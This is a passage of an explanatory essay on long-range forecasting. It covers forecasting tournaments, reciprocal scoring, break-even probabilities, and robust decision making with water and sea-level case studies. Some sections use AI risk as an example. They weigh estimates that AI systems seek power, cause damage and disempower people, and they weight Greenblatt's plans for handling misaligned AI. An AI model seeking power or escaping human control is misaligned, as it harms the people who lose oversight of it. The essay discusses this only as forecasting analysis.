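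The result depends on only three countries that went nuclear, and these cases were not independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The researchers chose topics that change slowly. Participants answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, which led them to answer zero 65% of the time.

A different history could also have changed which group scored better. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, their average logarithmic score on that question would have been 3.21, compared with 2.63 for the others, where lower is better.

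### AI results that forecasters rated too low

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups gave low probabilities to what AI then achieved:

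| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

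All four results depended on the same rapid progress in language models. Counting them as one surprise gives odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that the experts understood AI better, depending on which result one uses. If the four had been independent, multiplying the ratios of their probabilities would have given odds of about 65 to 1.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but not climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate.

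Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not beat the trend rule. These rules do well on questions about rare events or slow trends, and many of the questions were of that kind. They can't help predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because there is no trend to extend and the no-change rule simply assumes that it won't.

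### Near-term indicators

When an outcome is decades away, people can look for earlier events that should be more likely on one path than on another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A worried group put it at 20%, and a sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would be expected to change their beliefs about that risk the most.

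The exercise is worthwhile because the final outcome would be a poor test of the two groups' forecasts. The sceptics put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the odds in favour of the sceptics rise by a factor of only 1.25 (0.9988/0.80). A catastrophe would raise the odds in favour of the worried group by a factor of about 167 (0.20/0.0012), but too late to be of use.

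An indicator has to be connected to the outcome, and forecasters may disagree about that connection too. One possible indicator in the tournament was a forecaster's short-range accuracy. If the most accurate forecasters had also been the most or least worried, that would have been a clue to the size of the long-term risk, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of that risk were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion didn't produce agreement either, and barely changed the estimates of the specialists or the superforecasters.

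### Forecasting another panel's answer

A government may want to know how many lives an immediate mask mandate would save, but the answer can never be observed, since the government will see deaths either with the mandate or without it, not both. Comparing ordinary conditional forecasts for the two cases can mislead, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. A forecaster may therefore expect more deaths with a mandate even if she believes that masks save lives.

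Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward careful answers to such questions. They divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay her more the closer her prediction is. If she expects the other group to work hard and reason well, her best strategy is to do the same.

A forecaster rewarded for matching others could expect everyone to be lazy. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. All three could say zero and win. But if each knows that one of them will always do serious research, and that serious research leads to the same figure, the only winning strategy is to do the research. Rewarding forecasters for matching another group also discourages them from using information that group lacks. Large groups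 remedy this, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In a randomised experiment on questions with verifiable answers, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those who received ordinary scores, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters ranked 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues consider the ranking sound in hindsight, but there were no true answers to compare it with, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

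The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate effort in place of a proper score, but it can't expose a mistake that both groups share. A superforecaster who privately gave AI a 20% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have scored best under the method by predicting close to her colleagues' 2.3%. The LEAP question about the panel's later verdict has a similar weakness, as well as confusing wording. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), recommend such methods only as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

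### Agreement across methods

Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates for advanced AI a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and computer models all show it. In a large survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. But Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of a particular year as weak, and point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

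Agreement among forecasts is much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If five forecasts have errors of equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 times that of a single forecast, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. The five forecasts are therefore less informative than two independent ones, for which the figure would be 0.5. The same applies to the overlapping emissions studies.

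A forecast can also come true because people acted on it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a timetable that chipmakers tried to meet. Its accuracy is partly a result of their efforts. Forecasts that AI will arrive early could likewise attract the investment that makes them correct.

### What would count against each set of weights

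An outcome can count against a probability between 0 and 100% only if that probability is compared with another forecast of the same event. Any odds in the table are the ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened.

| Case | Weights | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| French nuclear study | A probability for each of 64 scenarios | The actual outcome, for experts whose corrected probability for it was zero |
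| Exercises on Canada and Japan | Probabilities adding up to well over 1 | The total alone, whatever happens |
| Emissions scenarios from the IPCC and ScenarioMIP | None, except that the highest emissions are "implausible" | Annual emissions near 126 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2100 |
| Probabilities for warming above 3°C | 17% from Venmans and Carr, 35 to 40% from Rebonato and colleagues | More than 3°C, by about 2 to 1 against Venmans and Carr; less, by about 1.3 to 1 against Rebonato and colleagues |
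| OECD and British AI scenarios | None | No outcome, though a stall would fall outside the British set |
| LEAP survey | 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" | A very different share in the panel's vote |
| AI catastrophe by 2070 | 5% from Carlsmith, 77% from Soares | A catastrophe, by 15 to 1 against Carlsmith; none, by 4 to 1 against Soares |
| Transformative AGI by 2043 | 0.4% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Its arrival, by 25 to 1 compared with a rival who gave 10% |
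| *AI 2027* | 25 to 40% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, in the revised models | No such coder by then, by less than 2 to 1 compared with a rival who gave 5% |

When a forecast gives an event a low probability, the event's absence is only weak evidence for the forecast, while its occurrence would be strong evidence against it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. If it has not arrived by then, the evidence will favor their estimate over a rival estimate of 10% by only about 1.1 to 1. The complete *AI 2027* story is even harder to test. Its authors expected events to depart from it, so a departure would be almost no evidence against the probabilities they assigned.

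Vague wording can make a claim impossible to test, as with "quality before growth" in the French study and "implausible" in the newest emissions scenarios. Open Philanthropy found that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to grade, and that the data needed to grade others may no longer exist.

Estimates that give a probability for every step can be tested before the final date. Suppose AI systems seek power and cause $1 trillion of damage, but people stay in control. The damage would favour Carlsmith's estimate over the superforecasters' by 2.6 to 1, because he gave that step 65% and they gave it 25%. People staying in control would favour the superforecasters' estimate by 1.6 to 1, because they gave disempowerment 5% and he gave it 40%.

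## How likelihood decides which paths get attention

Forecasts influence what people study and prepare for now, even when nobody can check them for decades. The consulting firm SEMA, for example, made the most probable combination of its hypotheses the reference scenario and worked out only two other scenarios. But the most likely path may be one where little is at stake or where preparation achieves very little.

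### Probability, stakes and the difference effort makes

Decision theorists usually compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For someone choosing which path to work on, the rule becomes

priority = probability × stakes × difference that effort makes,

where the stakes are what could be lost on that path and the last factor is the share of the loss that the effort would prevent.

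Suppose a water agency can afford one programme and considers three paths for its region's rainfall:

| Path | Probability | Loss without preparation | Share the programme would prevent | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall stays the same | 60% | $50 million | 10% | $3 million |
| Moderate drying | 30% | $400 million | 20% | $24 million |
| Severe, lasting drought | 10% | $2,000 million | 5% | $10 million |

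Steady rainfall is the most likely path. Severe drought has the highest expected loss, at $200 million, compared with $120 million for moderate drying and $30 million for steady rainfall. Yet the agency should prepare for moderate drying first, because it can do much more about that than about a drought that empties its reservoirs.

The order depends on all three factors. If a programme could prevent more than 12% of the losses from a severe drought, that path would move to the top, even though its probability would still be 10%. The order also changes as work gets done. Once the agency has prepared for moderate drying, a second programme might prevent only another 5% of the loss, worth $6 million, so severe drought would then come first.

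Some measures help on several paths, and their benefits add up. A recycling plant that prevents 10% of the loss under steady rainfall, 15% under moderate drying and 5% in a severe drought has an expected benefit of $31 million. At the same cost, it is a better choice than the programme designed for moderate drying.

People usually study unlikely paths because the stakes are large, which is why some climate researchers want to keep the highest emissions scenarios for stress tests. But applying the rule requires a number for each factor, and people often know even less about what their effort would achieve than about how likely a path is.

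### Break-even probability

A planner can often decide without an exact probability. Suppose a hedge (a precaution against one particular future) costs 4 and prevents a loss of 100. If the future has probability p, the hedge saves 100p on average, so it pays when 100p is greater than 4, or when p is above 4%. This threshold is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of the hedge / loss it prevents.

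The planner only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 4%. Venmans and Carr put the chance of more than 3°C of warming at 17%, and Rebonato and colleagues put it at 35 to 40%. If the loss of 100 occurs only above 3°C, the hedge is worth buying on either estimate. The disagreement would matter if the hedge cost 25, because the threshold would then be 25%, which lies between the two estimates.

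The threshold is only as accurate as the two figures used to calculate it. If the hedge prevents half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 8%. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt the planner, she may reasonably buy the hedge at a probability below 4%, as homeowners do when they pay more for insurance than they get back in claims on average. And when experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%, as they do for some of the AI risks, a threshold of 4% doesn't settle the dispute, because the estimates fall on both sides of it.

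### When a path is worth studying

The same example shows when research is worth paying for. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning it rather than before. Information has no value for a decision that it could not change.

Suppose the planner gives the bad future a probability of 3%. Her expected loss is 3, so she does not buy the hedge, which costs 4. A study has a 20% chance of raising her probability to 12% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.75%. (These must average to 3% if her present estimate already accounts for what the study might find.) If the probability rises to 12%, she buys the hedge for 4 and avoids an expected loss of 12, a gain of 8. If it falls, she still does not buy the hedge, so she gains nothing from the study. The study is therefore worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to her.

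A second study would move her probability to either 2.2% or 3.8%. It has no value for this decision because she would not buy the hedge in either case. A study of a future with a 50% probability would also have no value if it could only move the probability to 30% or 70%. That future is much more uncertain than the one at 3%, but she should buy the hedge whether its probability is 30%, 50% or 70%.

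So a path can deserve study because its probability is near a threshold, even if it is neither the most likely path nor the most uncertain. The planner also has to learn the answer in time to use it, which for the height of the sea wall means before the wall is built.

### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making (RDM) applies these ideas to problems with too many uncertainties to assess one at a time. It grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer models of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war while the British fleet was still on its way. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics questioned the value of that insight.

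Steven Bankes, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and David Groves developed an answer, which is to use a model to find out how a plan could fail. Lempert had recommended this approach for climate policy in 2004, and the four set out the full method in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006). An analysis usually has five steps:

1. The people responsible for a decision list their goals, the available plans and the uncertain factors that could affect them.
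2. A computer simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. A statistical program looks for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The analysts work out how likely those conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better, and compare this threshold with whatever evidence exists.
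5. They design plans that avoid the failures, often by postponing some actions until a warning sign appears, and test these plans in the same way.

A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best plan in any of them. The third step is scenario discovery, which Groves and Lempert (2007) applied to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. In ordinary scenario planning, a team chooses scenarios and then tests its plans on them, whereas in scenario discovery the team tests a plan first and uses the results to define scenarios that describe the conditions in which it performs poorly.

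Analysts often measure a plan's performance by regret, the difference between its result and the best result that any available plan would have achieved in the same future. In the hedge example, someone who buys the hedge has a regret of 4 if the bad future does not happen and none if it does. Someone who doesn't buy it has a regret of 96 if the bad future happens. A planner who minimises the largest possible regret will therefore always buy the hedge, even if the chance of a loss is one in a million. The fourth step is needed because the method only postpones the question of likelihood until it is clear which likelihood matters.

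### A threshold for the Port of Los Angeles

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) applied the fourth step to rising sea levels in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*. They asked whether the Port of Los Angeles should harden a container terminal against flooding during the terminal's next upgrade. The terminal's electric cables run 2.8 metres above mean sea level, and the highest anomaly that tide gauges recorded there in a century was about 1.5 metres. Because of this margin, the port would consider hardening only during an upgrade, when it is cheapest. The researchers assumed that hardening would then add 1% to the cost of the upgrade.

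If the port does not harden the terminal and flooding later becomes too frequent, it has to upgrade early and lose the rest of the terminal's useful life. For a terminal with a lifetime of L years, an early upgrade after τ years costs

(L − τ) / L × e^(−dτ)

as a share of the upgrade's price, where d is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. The study used 5% a year. For a lifetime of 50 years, the formula gives the following thresholds:

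| Years until flooding forces an early upgrade | Present cost, as a share of the upgrade's price | Break-even probability of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.5% | 2% |
| 30 | 8.9% | 11% |
| 40 | 2.7% | 37% |
| 48 | 0.4% | None: hardening never pays |

A probability of about 2% would justify hardening the terminal against a flood risk that develops within ten years, but even certainty would not justify it if the risk develops just before the terminal is due for replacement. An engineer who knew only the probability of extreme sea levels by 2100 couldn't make this decision, because it also depends on when the water rises and how long the terminal lasts.

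Sriver and colleagues treated some factors as more uncertain than others. They fitted a single probability distribution to the gradual part of sea-level rise, using about two centuries of observations. For poorly understood processes, such as sudden changes in the flow of polar ice, they used ranges: an extra rise of 0 to 30 millimetres a year, beginning at any time between 2010 and 2100. They also used ranges for the terminal's lifetime (30 to 100 years) and the yearly chance of flooding the port would tolerate (5 to 50%). Analysts who treat a well-understood factor as deeply uncertain waste computing time. The opposite mistake is more serious, since it can produce a plan that fails in futures nobody tested.

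They also ran a conventional analysis with probability distributions for sea-level rise, which led to similar recommendations. Starting from the decision still has an advantage, because it lets people who disagree about polar ice see whether their disagreement affects the decision about the terminal at all. This can be useful because more research does not always bring experts into agreement. Sriver and colleagues note that assessments of future sea-level rise have diverged in recent decades as models of the physical processes improved.

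### Water for the Inland Empire

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected to serve another 300,000 by 2025. In 2005 it got more than half of its water from the ground, about a third from imports and 1% from recycling. It planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycling more than sixfold over the next two decades, assuming the climate would stay the same.

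The RAND team first tested the plan on four conventional scenarios, shown as a grid in Lempert (2008), *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*. In a slightly warmer and wetter climate, the agency had no shortages, whether or not it met its goals for recycling and groundwater. In a hotter and drier climate, it had shortages in 19% of years if it met the goals and in 42% if it missed them. The grid showed that the goals were worth meeting, but it left out other uncertainties, such as how a drier climate would affect imports.

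For its full analysis, RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) combined projections from 21 climate models. These suggested that winter rain and snow could increase by roughly 10% by 2030 but were more likely to decrease, by up to 20%. The report then simulated the water agency's plan in 200 futures in which precipitation declines. It counted a future as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the expected cost if all of the agency's assumptions hold.

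The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. In one of them, the agency paid $3.4 billion for its supplies and another $1.9 billion because of shortages. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely when three things happened together: precipitation fell a great deal, climate change cut imports sharply, and less rain seeped into the local groundwater basin. According to Lempert, these three factors explain 70% of the failures. The conventional scenarios had emphasised whether the agency met its recycling goal, which was not one of the three factors.

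The team compared nine plans. Some added measures at once and never changed. Under others, the agency would monitor its reserves and add more efficiency measures and stormwater capture if the five-year average fell too low. Just letting the agency update the original plan in this way reduced failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every available measure at the start eliminated nearly all of them, but it would have required staff time and political goodwill that the model did not include. The agency decided to invest more in efficiency soon, monitor the results and adapt later.

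It could make this decision without a precise probability of severe drying because it expected many local sources, including efficiency, to become cheaper than imported water. Developing them would save money even if the climate stayed the same, so the break-even probability of severe drying was zero. Few planners have this advantage, and the case would have been a harder test of the method if early action had been expensive.

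At workshops, local politicians, residents and the agency's managers found these scenarios more useful for planning than conventional ones, but much harder to explain to decision-makers. After the last workshop, 40% of participants considered bad outcomes from climate change more likely than they had before. This may have been reasonable, since they had seen new evidence. But they had also spent the day looking at ways the plan could fail, and Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan suggest that this alone can raise the probabilities people assign.

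### Whether the weights come back in

Critics of methods like RDM object that someone still has to choose the futures, and that this choice amounts to weighting them. Suppose the port's plan fails whenever polar ice adds more than 20 millimetres a year to sea-level rise. If the analysts sample evenly from 0 to 30 millimetres, the plan fails in a third of the futures, but if they sample from 0 to 60, it fails in two thirds. Futures outside the chosen range get no weight. Anyone who reads the share of failures as a probability is therefore treating the analysts' range as a forecast, as users of the IPCC's emissions scenarios did when they weighted the scenarios equally.

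The reply is that the useful result is the boundary at 20 millimetres, which stays in the same place whether the range ends at 30 or 60. The range only has to be wide enough to include the boundary, and Sriver and colleagues chose their ranges with this in mind. Analysts consider likelihood only after they have found the boundary, and they can then compare several experts' distributions with it. They can also keep only futures that fit the past. An early RDM study of climate policy used 1,611 simulated futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

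This reply works for boundaries but not for counts of failures. The Inland Empire's original plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, but this does not mean it had a 60% chance of failure, partly because the team had left out every future with more rain. Comparing those 120 failures with the updated plan's 30 is safer. If the 30 are all among the 120, as seems likely when the updates only add measures, the updated plan fails less often however the futures are weighted. But when two plans fail in different futures, comparing the counts assumes that the futures are equally likely, and the planner needs probabilities to choose between the plans.

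The simulations can search thousands of combinations of the factors in the model, but they will miss a surprise caused by a factor the model leaves out, just as a panel of experts would.

### Question clusters and conditional trees

Once planners know which futures matter, they can ask forecasters to watch for signs of them. In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting tournaments. Planners first write several scenarios without considering how likely each one is. For each scenario, they then write several short-term questions whose answers would suggest that the world is moving towards it. Skilled forecasters estimate the probabilities of the possible answers.

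The water agency could ask whether the mountain snowpack will fall below a certain level within three years, whether the state will cut deliveries of imported water, and whether the local water table will drop. One dry winter could lower the snowpack that far by chance, but all three events together would be a reason to bring forward the measures in the agency's plan. The cut in deliveries would add little evidence beyond the low snowpack, though, if the state made it only because the snowpack was low.

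The Forecasting Research Institute uses a method called conditional trees to find informative questions. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their view of a distant outcome, then what they would want to know next if that event happened and if it did not, so that the questions branch. In a 2024 study, interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their minds. The tree questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

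The difference is large, but it rests on what eight people expected to learn. People may change their minds less than they predict, as the participants in the institute's tournament on existential risk did after months of discussion.

### The pilot study with METR

In 2025 the institute and METR surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, using conditional forecasts to find out which test results should change people's expectations about AI. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress would count as tripled if "effective compute" grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in algorithms. For example, it rises fourfold if developers use twice the computing power and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a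 given performance.

The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave probabilities on the assumption that AI had achieved certain results:

- If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the medians are 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.
- If AI beats people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, neither group changes its forecast much, because many participants expected this to happen by 2027 anyway.
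- If a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers, the expert group considers a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remain far more sceptical.

Success at the month-long projects would reduce the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. A failure would also give them information. Suppose a superforecaster gives a probability of 8% now, would give 18% if AI succeeds at the projects, and thinks it has a 30% chance of succeeding. Her probability if it fails has to be (8% − 0.3 × 18%) / 0.7, or about 3.7%. If the break-even probability for the hedge is 4%, she would still favour it after a success but not after a failure.

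The experts' median barely moved, so the result might have little value for a typical expert in the group. The informative test would probably also be harder to run than RE-Bench, because each project takes a month instead of a day.

The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The survey covered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that progress had tripled or increased tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took a tripling to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such drastic changes.

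A government deciding whether to prepare for these events would therefore learn more from studying how faster AI research could lead to a disaster or an energy boom than from measuring the speed of that research, because the two groups disagree mainly about what faster research would lead to. The pilot can only suggest this, since it had just 18 participants, some of whom gave answers several orders of magnitude apart and seem to have read the definitions differently. METR wants to explore the disagreement further before running a larger survey.

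### Working on the futures where effort matters most

For one person or a small organisation, the last factor in the priority rule, the difference that effort makes, can vary more between futures than the probabilities do. Some researchers therefore concentrate on the futures in which their own work would have the most influence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a useful list of futures for this purpose in 2025. He described four plans for dealing with misaligned AI, which differ in how much political will exists to carry them out. The probabilities and effects in the table are invented to show how the weighting works:

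| Plan | Situation | Probability | Reduction in catastrophe risk from one research project | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows years of slower development | 5% | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |
| B | The US government secures a lead of a year or more for safety work | 15% | 0.4 points | 0.06 points |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of some months on safety | 30% | 1 point | 0.30 points |
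| D | The company mostly ignores the danger, but a few employees work on it | 50% | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |

Given these figures, the researcher should design the project for Plan C, even though Plan D is the most likely. In Plan A, governments would fund so much research that one more project would add little. In Plan D, the company might not use the results.

Effort can also change how likely each future is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% under Plan D and 20% under Plan C. A campaign that shifts two percentage points of probability from D to C would lower the total risk by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points, more than the research project achieves under any of the plans. Anyone who treats the probabilities as fixed when ranking options would overlook this one.

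Weighting paths by influence risks leading people to plan for the futures they would like. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in a 2022 essay that researchers who adopt one convenient but improbable assumption tend to add another, until their work has little to do with the real world. A project might be useful only if progress is slow, companies cooperate and the technical problem turns out to be easy. If each condition has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 2.7%. Even if the project would then be ten times as valuable as a more general one, its expected value is only 27% as large.

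People may also mistake the comfortable future for a probable one, which is why Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to build their plans around it. Writing down the probability of each assumption helps with both mistakes. It helps less with wishful estimates of influence, because a researcher who overestimates her project's influence will rank the future it is designed for too highly even if all her probabilities are right.
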